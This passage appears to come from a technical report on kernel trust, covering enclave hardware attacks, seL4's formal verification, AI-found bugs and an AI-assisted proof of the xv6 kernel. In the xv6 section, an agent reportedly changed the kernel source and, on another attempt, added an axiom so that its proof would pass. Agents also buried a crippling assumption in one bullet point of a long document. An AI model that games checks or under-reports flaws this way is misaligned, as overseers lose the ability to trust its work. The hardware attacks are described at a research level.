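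Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, estimated the overhead for a busy server making 61,000 requests a second. If each request needs two round trips of 1,000 cycles, the round trips add 122 million cycles a second, or 4 per cent of one 3-gigahertz processor core. On a four-core machine that Linux keeps a quarter busy, the load rises by about 4 per cent. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and a design that passes each request through many components would have more overhead. The overhead would hardly matter for a signing server, which spends much of its time on cryptography.

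Enclaves have given up more security for speed. Intel's original SGX for personal computers encrypted data differently at every write, but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version dropped this feature to protect up to a terabyte, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted text.

### When the hardware is in the wrong hands

In 2025 and 2026 several research groups exploited that change by inserting a small circuit between a server's processor and its memory modules. Battering RAM, an attack developed at KU Leuven, used a circuit that cost less than 50 euros. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment costing under $1,000 for watching the traffic to and from memory, compared with about $170,000 cited in earlier work. Because the encrypted text repeats, the researchers could recognise patterns in it and recover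 secret keys from current Intel and AMD servers.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 of parts to make the memory ignore selected writes, so the processor kept reading old data. The memory encryption does not prevent this, because old data still decrypts correctly and the processor cannot tell that it is out of date.

The attestation keys matter most for the signing server. Chuang and colleagues extracted one from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign false reports that software was running in an enclave. A company checking such a report learns only that a genuine Intel key signed it. The company's TCB therefore includes the physical security of every machine whose key it would accept, not just the one it rented.

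AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix, because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel has indicated that an update cannot repair the memory encryption in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) judges that waiting for new hardware is unrealistic and notes that guarded data centres resist these attacks better, since someone has to install the device. Some services now check that a machine is in a known data centre, which is sensible but means trusting the operator's staff again. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government as threats.

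Some recent attacks need only software. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious provider can interfere with the start-up of AMD's security processor, leaving memory protections unset while every check passes. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that recovers data from inside AMD processors, including data that belongs to protected virtual machines.

The Linux and microkernel servers are no better defended against someone who can open the case, since they do not claim to encrypt memory. But their owners know they are trusting whoever has access to the building. Enclaves were meant to remove the need for that trust, and they do so only as far as very complicated hardware works as designed.

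### Cheap bug-finding

Finding faults in a large TCB used to take rare skill, which helped protect it. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used its programming tool Claude Code to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, one of them 23 years old. "I have never found one of these in my life before," he told a conference, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*.

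The number of flaws found with AI models rose quickly during 2026. LWN's *Firefox* (2026) reported in April that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. A reader noted that an earlier model had accounted for 22 fixes in version 148, though the two searches were not a controlled comparison. By May, according to Forkast, organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

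Firefox's developers see this as good news. Attackers have always been able to spend months looking for a single bug, and cheap searches let defenders find the same bugs first. Anthropic expects defenders to gain in the long run but thinks attackers could have the advantage in the short term. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, worries more about what happens after bugs are found, since people still have to decide which reports are real and fix the code.

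Better searching also revives the possibility Bernstein raised, that programmers could remove the faults from a large TCB instead of shrinking it. For Linux to have as few faults as an unproved microkernel, they would have to remove all but one in every 2,600 and add none in new code. A fault that did no harm while nobody could find it needs urgent repair once a model can find it for a modest sum. One flaw in a Linux file system affected more than 16.4 million systems, and Forkast reported that the only remedy was to update the kernel and restart each machine.

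If the signing server ran on Linux, its owner would have to install that update immediately. The protected virtual machine would need it just as urgently if it ran the same Linux. On the microkernel, the file system holds only an encrypted copy of the key, so the update could wait for the next scheduled maintenance.

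## What has been proved about a kernel, and what does the proof leave out?

The signing server's owner could put off that update only if the microkernel kept the file system away from the key. A mathematical proof shows that seL4 does this, under stated conditions. A team in Sydney finished the central part of the proof on 29 July 2009. They wrote it for Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a step only if it follows logically from earlier ones. Unfinished steps are marked "sorry", and the kernel's developers still celebrate the day the last "sorry" was removed, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

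### Three descriptions of the same kernel

The proof connects three descriptions of seL4. The abstract specification uses sets, lists and functions to define what each system call does, but not how. The executable model adds how each call works, down to the data structures. The team first wrote this model in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, so that the designers could run test programs on it while the proof engineers reasoned about it. The third description is the C code, which programmers translated by hand from the Haskell version to make the kernel fast. Nobody has to trust their translation, because the proof covers the C code itself.

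One description refines another if it allows only behavior that the other also allows. The team proved that the executable model refines the abstract specification and that the C code refines the executable model. Together, these two proofs establish functional correctness, meaning that the C code never does anything the abstract specification forbids.

The scheduler chooses which program runs next. In the original paper, *seL4*, the abstract specification lets it pick any program that is ready, or the idle program, which does nothing. The executable model keeps a queue of ready programs for each priority and takes the first program from the highest queue that isn't empty. Suppose A has priority 2 and B has priority 1, and both are ready, while C has priority 3 but is waiting for the disc. The specification allows A, B or the idle program to run next, and the executable model picks A.

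| | Abstract specification | Executable model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Ready programs: {A, B} | Queue 3: empty. Queue 2: A. Queue 1: B |
| Possible next program | A, B or the idle program | A |

To compare the two, the proof needs a relation R between their states. Here R(σ, s) holds if the queues in the model's state s contain exactly the programs in the specification's ready set σ. The engineers must then prove this for every kernel operation:

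If R(σ, s) holds and the model can step from s to s′, then the specification can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

The scheduler meets the specification because it takes A from a queue, R guarantees that A is in the ready set, and the specification allows any program in that set. The same argument holds for any number of programs.

If the routine that makes C wait for the disc fails to remove C from queue 3, the scheduler will run C, which the specification forbids, even though the scheduler's own code is correct. The proof fails at the waiting routine, because the queues then contain a program that is missing from the ready set. Every routine that writes to memory must likewise leave the queues intact. A fact that must hold before and after every kernel call, such as every queued program being in the ready set, is called an invariant. Proving invariants took 80 per cent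 of the effort of the first refinement proof.

The proof models programs outside the kernel as able to change their own memory in any way at any moment, so the result also holds for malicious programs. It rules out Bob's trick with the overflowing sum, stray pointers in the kernel, and system calls that never return.

The first refinement led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable model. About half of these changes corrected mistakes in the design, such as a missing check on a user's input. The second refinement exposed 160 bugs in the C code. Testing, early use and automatic analysis had caught only 16 of these.

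### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

A correct implementation of a bad specification is still insecure, as System Z showed. The team therefore proved security properties of the specification itself.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes two theorems about unauthorised changes. The first, authority confinement, is that no component can ever gain more authority than the written access policy predicts. The second, integrity, is that a component can change only what the policy lets it change. In the signing server, the network software has the right to send messages to the signing program. An attacker who captures the network software can wake the signing program and fill its message buffer, but cannot change the rest of its memory.

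Integrity proved for the specification automatically holds for the code, because the code can do nothing that the specification forbids. Confidentiality can be lost when the specification leaves choices open. If it lets the scheduler choose any ready program, for example, the code might choose A when a secret bit is one and B when it is zero. Both choices are legal, but anyone watching the order learns the bit. The seL4 team had to remove such choices from the specification before *From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) could prove that the kernel preserves confidentiality.

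The theorem covers covert channels through the kernel's own variables but not timing channels. It applies only between security domains, which are groups of programs that take turns running on a schedule, so it doesn't cover programs within the same domain.

Availability means that one program cannot starve another of resources. For memory, it follows from integrity, because seL4 never allocates memory on its own. At start-up the kernel hands all free memory to the first program, which shares it out. To have the kernel create something, a program must supply the memory from its own share, so the kernel can't run out and Bob's program can't use up Alice's memory.

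Limiting processor time requires a newer scheduler, which gives each program a budget. Heiser's 2026 article, *seL4*, gives the example of a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds of computing every 100 milliseconds and a network driver that must be able to interrupt it. If the driver may use at most 2 microseconds in every 10, it takes no more than a fifth of the processor, and the loop finishes in about 25 milliseconds, long before its deadline.

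All these theorems depend on the system being set up correctly, and a real system starts with tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. Engineers can describe the intended permissions in a special language and have a standard program set up the system at start-up. As of 2018, the proof of that program covered a detailed model of it rather than its code.

### From the C code to the machine code

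Processors run the compiler's output, and C leaves some meanings open, so a compiler might give the code a different meaning from the one assumed in the proof. The tool that takes GCC out of the kernel's TCB translates both the C code, as interpreted in the proof, and the compiled machine code into a common form, then uses automatic solvers to show that corresponding functions behave alike. According to *The seL4 verification project*, a web page by Trustworthy Systems, the University of New South Wales (UNSW) research group that created seL4, the check works on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors. An older Trustworthy Systems page limited the result to moderate levels of compiler optimisation.

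### What the proof cost

Published figures for the cost differ mainly because they count different things.

| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | Heiser gives 8,500 lines of C. About 1,200 lines of start-up code lie outside the proof |
| Design and programming | 2.5 person-years | Includes the specification and the Haskell version |
| Proof of functional correctness | 11 person-years | Work specific to seL4 |
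| Tools and libraries for the proof | 9 person-years | Reusable for other kernels |
| Proof text, original project | 200,000 lines | Includes libraries and automatically generated proofs |
| Proof text, 2026 | Well over a million lines | Includes the later security properties and other processors |

The team expected a second kernel of this kind to take about 8 person-years, including the proof. A standard cost model predicted half that for writing such a kernel with no assurance. Heiser maintains that seL4 cost no more than high-assurance code engineered in the traditional way, which comes with no guarantee.

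Changing the kernel afterwards requires more proof work. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Another change, to speed up replies between programs, touched less than 5 per cent of the code but broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

Heiser also reports that effort grows with roughly the square of the specification's size, so doubling a kernel quadruples the work. If Linux's specification were 2,600 times as long as seL4's, as its code is, the same method would take 11 × 2,600² person-years, or about 74 million. That figure is not a forecast, but it explains why the seL4 team was so stubborn about keeping things out of the kernel.

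Splitting a system into ten equal parts and proving each separately would ideally take a tenth of the effort of proving it whole. The parts of a microkernel are too interdependent for this to help much. The services that run above it are easier to verify, and Heiser's group expects to finish verifying LionsOS, its operating system built on seL4, in 2027. Most LionsOS components have fewer than 500 lines, which is small enough for largely automatic tools.

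### What stood proved in 2026

seL4 has been verified only in particular configurations, each a specific processor with specific features switched on. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the results announced during 2026.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
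| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with the new scheduler | Yes, since 2026 | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes | No | No | No |

Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification, completed both 2026 results. It is now adapting the scheduler proof to 64-bit Arm. The signing server relies on hardware that stops devices from writing to memory they should not reach, and none of the proofs covers that hardware.

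seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw in an unverified configuration for Intel processors. A malicious virtual machine, working with the program that manages it, could use the flaw to run its own code inside the kernel.

Every proof in the table also assumes that the kernel runs on one processor core. The original design disabled interrupts during nearly all kernel work, so each system call ran without interruption. With several cores, one system call can change the scheduler's queues while another is reading them. The group is now verifying a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core.

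Two other projects have verified kernels that run on several processor cores. Gu, Shao and colleagues at Yale University published CertiKOS in 2016, a kernel of about 6,500 lines that allows several cores to run its code at once. They proved its functional correctness in layers, so that after they had proved a lock correct, the layers above could treat it as a single indivisible step. Li and colleagues at Columbia University, who published SeKVM in 2021, instead started from KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, and moved everything that protects those machines' data into a core of about 3,800 lines. They proved that this core protects the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine even if an attacker controls the rest of Linux. The proof doesn't guarantee availability, since Linux still controls whether a virtual machine runs.

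### Attacks on a helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested seL4 on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size autonomous helicopter. In 2013 hired attackers broke into the original software and could have crashed the aircraft or flown it anywhere.

Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer in steps. They first moved its whole Linux system into a virtual machine on seL4, which by itself added no security. Next they split the system into several virtual machines with narrow links between them. Finally, they rewrote the communications, cryptography and mission management software as small separate components. They left the camera software on Linux, with its flaws unfixed.

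For the second round, the attackers received all the code and documentation, access to all external communications, and full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine. They could not break out of the virtual machine, and the most they could do was send false data to the mission software, which checked what it received. In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the flight continued safely and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

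This trial was more informative than most, although Anderson's objection to tiger teams still applies. The organisers gave the attackers access to everything up to the barrier between components, so the attackers' skill mattered only at the barrier, which the proof covers. The account comes from people who built seL4, and they concede that the argument for the security of the whole aircraft was informal. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to steal a drone running seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

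seL4 runs in electric cars that the Chinese manufacturer NIO has sold since 2024, in an aircraft-to-ground communication system and in national security systems. It has spread slowly because it comes without drivers, a file system or networking, and using it well takes rare expertise. Most successful projects either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several UNSW graduates. Only the proofs for a product's own configuration apply to that product.

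### Where verified systems have failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) examined three systems whose developers had proved them correct. Each ran across several machines that had to stay in agreement. By reading code and testing, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. They found none in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of ordinary code connecting the proved part to the network, the disc and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

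seL4's record has a similar shape. In seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the developers count no functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, but small defects in every kind of code or hardware behaviour that the proof takes on trust.

The kernel's cache instructions are one such case. Version 16, released in July 2026, fixed a fault present in every earlier version. On 32-bit Arm, a program could ask the kernel to clean the processor's cache for a page of memory that was no longer in use. The kernel did not check whether the page was in use, so the processor raised an error inside the kernel and the whole machine stopped. An attacker needed the right to rearrange memory, which the usual tools for building seL4 systems do not give to components. Verified configurations had the fault too, because the proof assumes that cache instructions work correctly. Four months before the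 release, Heiser had listed freedom from kernel crashes among the results of the proof, subject to its assumptions.

The developers then audited the code outside the proofs and released the results as version 17. They credited Anthropic with reporting some of the faults.

Specifications can also omit something important. In the scheduler example, the omission is harmless. The abstract specification allows the idle program to run even when others are ready, so a kernel that never ran anybody's program would have satisfied that part of it. The executable model, which the C code also refines, prevents this by specifying the order in which programs run. Without a second description like this, an omission can go unnoticed. Fonseca and colleagues found three specification bugs in systems with finished proofs.

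### Hardware and time

A proof about software relies on a model of the processor in which a memory cell keeps its value until something writes to it. Real memory chips pack their cells so tightly that repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in the next, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2015 researchers at Google used it to change the tables that control memory access, which let an ordinary program take over Linux. The same kind of flip on seL4 could give the network software access to the key even if the kernel ran correctly.

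Spectre, a family of attacks made public in 2018, exploits processor behavior that the model leaves out. Processors guess which way a program will branch and run ahead on that guess. If the guess is wrong, they discard the results, but traces remain in the cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker can recover secrets from those traces by timing their own reads. The processor still conforms to its published description, which doesn't cover timing.

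Programs can also use the cache to signal on purpose. Suppose Alice's Trojan horse and Bob's program take turns on one core and share no memory. Bob's program fills the cache with its own data. To send a one, the Trojan horse reads a lot of memory, which pushes Bob's data out. To send a zero, it does nothing. When Bob's program runs again, it times how long its data takes to read, and a slow read means a one. Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that the confidentiality proof assumes the model includes every relevant channel, and that the real model does not.

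Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes the group's remedy, time protection. The kernel must either divide each piece of hidden processor state between programs or reset it before switching between them. It can divide the large outer caches by giving the programs memory addresses that map to different parts of them. It can't divide the small caches inside the core this way, so it has to empty them. Emptying them takes longer if the Trojan horse has changed more, which would itself be a signal, so the kernel also waits until the longest time that emptying could take has passed before it starts Bob's program.

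In her 2019 doctoral thesis at UNSW, Qian Ge found that the Intel-type and Arm processors she tested lacked instructions to clear some of their hidden state, so no kernel could close every timing channel on them. Researchers at UNSW and ETH Zürich have since built an open RISC-V processor with a single instruction that clears everything inside the core and then waits for a fixed time. The proof that seL4 enforces time protection is unfinished, and it will apply only to processors with features of this kind.

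### The manual and the proof tool

Programmers write for the kernel they read about in its reference manual, and the manual is in English. Someone who wants to prove a program correct needs its promises in precise form. For the call that collects a signal, the promise might be:

{a signal is waiting} receive {the caller has the signal, and nothing else it can see has changed}

Researchers at UNSW have proved the main message loop of Microkit, a library for building systems on seL4, by assuming guarantees like this one. Sison points out that nobody had proved that these guarantees follow from seL4's specification. The hard case is a call that has to wait, which begins when one program asks for a signal and ends when another sends one. In between, the kernel may handle any number of unrelated calls, and the proof must show that none of them disturbs the waiting program. Sison knows of no earlier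 kernel proof that covers a call waiting on another program, although CertiKOS has one for a call waiting on a device. His group's first proofs are almost complete.

The gap has already produced errors. The kernel proof did not cover a library that includes a call to read or set a given number of another program's registers. Until version 16, the library ignored the number and copied the whole set, even when a programmer asked for only the first few.

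The last possible source of error is the proof tool. Isabelle's checking component is small, and the seL4 team estimated that anyone who doubted it could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines. Isabelle is therefore unlikely to accept a false theorem. The code around proof tools has been less reliable. The two tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found could lead developers to believe that a proof had succeeded when it had not.

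A more recent case involves Lean, which checks proofs and also runs programs written in its own language. In 2026 AI agents used it to write lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file returns the original for any file under a gigabyte. A programmer then had Anthropic's Claude attack lean-zip over a weekend without telling the model that the code was verified. To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!'s *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports more than 105 million runs on malformed input and no memory errors in the proved code.

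Claude did find two faults beside it. The part that opens ZIP archives had no theorems, and a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made it request more memory than the machine had and crash. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code beneath every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the processor can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program then reads the file into a space of 23 bytes. The same mistake let Bob into the payroll records, and here a ZIP file of 156 bytes could trigger it. The fault never made Lean accept any false theorem, but it was in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, so any program that let an outsider choose n was exposed, even if it had been proved correct.

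## Has AI made proofs of kernels cheap?

Nobody had to trust the AI agents that wrote lean-zip's proof, because a proof checker tests every proof the same way, even if its author is malicious. The trusted computing base therefore includes the checker but not the author. Language models write fluent text that is sometimes wrong. Somebody has to find a mistake in a program, but the checker rejects a mistake in a proof and the model tries again.

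This works only if the proof's author cannot change what must be proved. *LARK* (2026) applies the idea to programs for graphics processors, which engineers also call kernels but which are unrelated to operating systems. The task fixes the theorem before an agent sees the program, and Lean checks every proof, so an agent's error can make a proof fail but cannot produce a certificate for the wrong theorem. An author with more freedom could weaken the theorem, alter the program, or add an axiom, which is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Agents tried all three while verifying xv6, an operating-system kernel.

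### Two researchers and a teaching kernel

xv6 is a small version of Unix for teaching, which students extend in lab assignments. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, described how the two of them verified it in 102 days with AI agents running on Claude Code. Both work at MIT, and Kaashoek is one of xv6's creators. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Unlike seL4, it keeps its file system and drivers in privileged mode, runs on several processor cores at once, and allows interrupts while it is working. Nobody had designed it with proof in mind.

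The theorem is about the compiled kernel, which is 8,725 machine instructions long, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. It was proved in the proof checker Rocq, using RISC-V International's formal model of the processor. If a compiler like Thompson's inserted a trap door that broke the theorem, the proof would fail.

Working at this level is tedious. At one point xv6 finds a process's position in a table by dividing a distance in memory by 360, the size of one entry. The compiler avoids the slow division instruction. It shifts the number three places to the right, which divides it by 8, and then multiplies by

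M = 0x4fa4fa4fa4fa4fa5, where 45 × M = 1 in 64-bit arithmetic

The distance is always a multiple of 360, which is 8 × 45, so multiplying by M has the same effect as dividing by 45. The proof had to establish this and thousands of other details that few people would have the patience to work through by hand.

### Eight cores and one counter

Two cores that add one to a shared counter at the same time can lose an addition. Each loads the value, adds one and stores the result, so both may load 5 and store 6. A lock prevents this, but a direct proof of the kernel would have to consider every order in which eight cores and several devices might take their steps.

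Kaashoek and Zeldovich used concurrent separation logic instead. In this logic, a proof about a piece of code may use a memory location only if it owns that location, and two proofs can never own the same one at once. The rule for a lock that protects the counter is roughly:

(lock = 0 and the lock owns the counter) or (lock = 1 and some core owns the counter)

A core that changes the lock from 0 to 1 receives the counter and must return it before setting the lock back to 0. In between, the core's proof can treat the counter as private. A general theorem about the logic then extends the result to every possible order of events.

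The same bookkeeping exposes errors. One xv6 function changed the record of a process's parent without taking the lock that protects it. The function's proof could not get past that step because the function had never received ownership of the record.

The project found ten bugs in the kernel, one in the search program grep, one in the processor model and one in the tool that translates that model into Lean. Ten bugs in 6,657 lines is 1.5 per thousand, within Heiser's rule of thumb of one to three. In one case, creating too many links to a file made a counter wrap round to a negative number, and deleting a link then crashed the kernel. In another, the kernel loaded a new program without clearing the processor's store of recent instructions, so the processor could run instructions left over from an earlier process. A third had escaped notice because people had tested xv6 only on an emulator,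 a program that imitates the hardware, and the emulator's default setting differed from the RISC-V standard.

### What the agents could not do

The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, half of them 13 words or fewer. The agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but poor at choosing the concepts a specification should use. In the file system, for example, they described every operation in terms of the bytes on the disc, which made the specifications too long and fragile to use. The agents finished the proofs after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them introduce the concepts of a file record, a directory and a file tree. The researchers also had to work out which function should own which piece of shared data.

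When a task was too vague, agents kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal. The researchers would then discard the work and start again with a more precise request. Three parts of the project needed three attempts each, including the proof that the file system survives a power cut.

One agent could not prove that xv6 allocates new file records correctly, because another function contained a bug it had not spotted. It first changed xv6's source code so that the proof would succeed, and on another attempt it added an axiom. The researchers caught the first change because the agent could not write to the official copy of xv6, and the second because an automatic report listed every axiom the main theorem relied on. Once the bug was fixed, the agents found a genuine proof.

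A report of axioms could not have caught the next problem. The agents had proved that the file system stays consistent after a crash, but their theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disc. The theorem was true, and Rocq accepted it, but this assumption made it useless. An agent had recorded the fault in one bullet point of a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. The researchers learned of it only when they asked an agent to confirm that all the work was complete.

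### What the theorem covers

The main theorem describes what can appear on the console. If somebody types `echo hello world`, the only possible reply is `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. This holds whatever the timing of the cores and devices, and even if the power fails at any moment. The theorem also covers the shell, several small programs, and files that must survive a restart. If the user overwrites the shell, the guarantee about the console no longer holds, but user programs still cannot corrupt the kernel's memory.

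The theorem limits what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze at start-up would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich addressed this by running xv6 and checking that it replied.

The theorem also does not rule out information leaks. The researchers added a sandbox that stops an unverified program from opening files, but the theorem allows that program to print anything. A kernel that let it read other programs' memory would still satisfy the theorem. xv6 also has no user accounts or file permissions, so no rule keeps Bob out of the payroll file. The proof shows that the kernel can protect itself, which a reference monitor needs, but xv6 has no access matrix to enforce.

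The agents, the compiler and the kernel's own code are outside the trusted computing base. The base contains Rocq's proof checker, the command that lists the axioms, the processor model, the tool that translates that model into Rocq, and a script that copies the compiled kernel into Rocq. It also contains the researchers' own models of shared memory, the devices and power failure.

To know what the theorem means, a reader must also read or trust the definitions in its statement. These run to 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 for the processor model. In the 1970s Schroeder wanted a Multics kernel that one expert could check by reading it. For xv6, the definitions are about 70 per cent as long as the kernel, excluding the processor model.

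### xv6 beside seL4

| | seL4, original proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof text | 200,000 lines | 1,597,440 lines, including 331,166 that tools generated |
| Proof lines per line of kernel | 200,000 ÷ 8,700 ≈ 23 | 1,597,440 ÷ 6,657 ≈ 240 |
| Time, including tools | 20 person-years | 102 days for two people |
| Level of the proof | C code, with compiled code added later | Machine instructions |
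| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Correct behaviour | Every system call follows the abstract specification | Internal rules always hold, and the console shows only permitted text |
| Progress | Every system call finishes | Not proved |
| Confidentiality | Proved later, except for timing | Not proved |

At 220 working days per person-year, seL4's proof and tools took 4,400 days of work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich worked at most 204 days between them, about a twentieth as much, and that assumes neither took a day off.

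This comparison overstates the effect of AI. The seL4 team designed its kernel during the project and had to work out how to verify a kernel at all. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had verified file systems before, and they started with another 17 years of research, an existing logic for concurrent programs and a processor model that other people had written. In other respects the xv6 proof was harder, since the seL4 proof covers only one core and assumes that devices do not write directly to memory.

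The number of proof lines is a poor measure of difficulty. Only about 725,000 of the lines concern the xv6 kernel, or 109 for each line of code. The researchers also let the agents write long, specialised proofs because these are faster to check. AI models tend to write longer proofs than people anyway. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) compared successful proofs by Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 with human proofs of the same facts, and the median length was 24 lines for the model and 9 for people. When an agent later translated the xv6 project from Rocq into Lean, the proof shrank by about half.

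Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus the rent of some computers, but the $3,000 reflects a subscription deal and leaves out the researchers' own time. Their surviving records show 235 million tokens (fragments of words) of output and 2.5 billion of fresh input. At the prices Yang and colleagues gave for Sonnet models in 2025, $15 per million output tokens and $3 per million input tokens, those would have cost about $11,000, not counting another 172 billion tokens that the service reread from its cache. Even several times this amount would be far less than 20 person-years of salaries.

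### Benchmarks

Other researchers have tested AI proof-writing on larger sets of tasks, though with older models than are now available. In December 2025, Yang and colleagues published 849 tasks from eight verified projects in the programming language Rust, including an operating system and a memory allocator. Each task gave the model a function and its specification with the human proof removed. Sonnet 4.5 completed 81 per cent of the tasks, whereas an earlier AI system had completed 20 per cent.

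The model did worst on software that manages groups of servers, proving only 37 per cent of those tasks. Many of the human proofs there depend on an invariant stronger than the fact to be proved, so that it carries over from each step to the next, and the model could rarely find one. It also struggled when a project hid the details of a definition and supplied lemmas about it instead. It often tried to look inside the definition, although the lemmas were enough.

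Sonnet 4.5 also worked on proofs that the operating system's developers had not finished. In one file it completed ten lemmas in 12 minutes for $11 and found that five specifications were wrong, which the developers confirmed. One of these implied that removing the first item from a list always leaves a list without that item, which is false for [1, 1].

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system built around a small language model, which was trained on about 26,000 theorems from the seL4 proof and tested on others. The model suggests a next step, Isabelle accepts or rejects it, and other tools discard any resulting goal for which they can find a counterexample. The system then continues from the most promising state. It proved 77.6 per cent of the test theorems, compared with 40.3 per cent for Isabelle's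 best automatic tool alone.

Most of those theorems have short proofs. The ones the system proved account for only 36.2 per cent of the lines in the human proofs, and its success rate fell to about 20 per cent for proofs longer than ten lines. He and colleagues estimated that the system would save experts 79.8 per cent of their proof-writing effort, but that estimate counts a one-line theorem the same as a hundred-line one, so the share of lines is a better guide to the effort saved. Both benchmarks supply the theorem statements, and choosing those was the part of the xv6 project that needed people most.

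### Cryptographic code

Such tools suit cryptography because an algorithm usually has a published mathematical standard, which gives engineers most of the specification. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company verifies new algorithms in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library behind Windows and Azure. Engineers write the code in Rust, and Aeneas translates it into Lean for the proof. In slides from June, the Lean project (2026) quotes Son Ho of Microsoft as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

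The messaging app Signal is another target. The Lean project's Signal Shot plan is to translate Signal's Rust code with Aeneas and use AI to prove it correct. Google DeepMind also worked on verifying Signal's cryptographic code in October and November 2026, but press accounts differ on how much of the code the proofs cover.

A correct program can still implement a flawed protocol, the sequence of messages by which two phones agree on a key. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, by the verification company Cryspen, describes the company's work on protocols that Signal has redesigned to resist quantum computers. Cryspen analysed mathematical models of an earlier protocol, then worked with Signal on a newer one, SPQR, from design to code. Proofs of the protocol and the code do not cover the phone's operating system, which can read messages before the app encrypts them.

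### What still costs time

The upkeep of the xv6 proof is some evidence that AI has made kernel proofs easier to maintain. Any change to the source moves addresses throughout the compiled kernel and breaks many proofs. The researchers updated the proof for a new version 26 times, and the typical update took two prompts and 35 minutes of the agents' time, whereas one change to seL4 took about a person-year to re-prove. But the longest xv6 update, which followed the addition of a new check to the kernel and also required a specification change, took 12.2 hours. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that strengthening existing specifications was the slowest part of the project, since each change spread to many files. Rebuilding the proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

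No proof can show that a hardware model matches a real machine, so the model has to be tested. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 small programs to compare their model's behaviour with that of an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and found 35 differences. For instance, their model of the disc carried out requests in order, while the emulated disc sometimes reordered them, so they had to correct the model and redo part of the proof. The memory model still rules out some reorderings that the RISC-V standard allows, so the theorem doesn't cover processors that use them.

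The main disagreement is over specifications. Optimists expect AI to help with these too, and Sonnet 4.5 caught five faulty ones, which supports their view. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had agents try to prove a rough specification, expecting the proof to fail and show where the specification was wrong. But an agent can only expose a specification that is false or too weak for its purpose. The crash theorem about the fresh disc was true and easy to prove, and only someone who knew what it was meant to guarantee could see that it was worthless.

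The doubters have the stronger argument about security kernels. A kernel's specification must express a security policy, and people have long made mistakes about policies. System Z satisfied every condition of the Bell–LaPadula model while granting every request. An AI agent could easily prove today that System Z meets those conditions, and the checker would accept the proof.

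## Why has long-horizon security research been short of money?

Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6 in 102 days, but they built on 17 years of research that was funded long before AI agents could write proofs. Researchers who build high-assurance systems have complained since the 1970s that money for such long-term work is hard to get. The complaint needs checking, because governments and companies have spent a great deal on computer security since then. In 2005, a US presidential committee took long-term research to mean work with a horizon of more than five years, which is longer than a presidential term.

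### The plan of 1972 and how it ended

Anderson's panel gave the Air Force a budget for the fiscal years 1973 to 1978:

| Part of the plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| Prototype of a secure system, including the kernel | $8.00 million |
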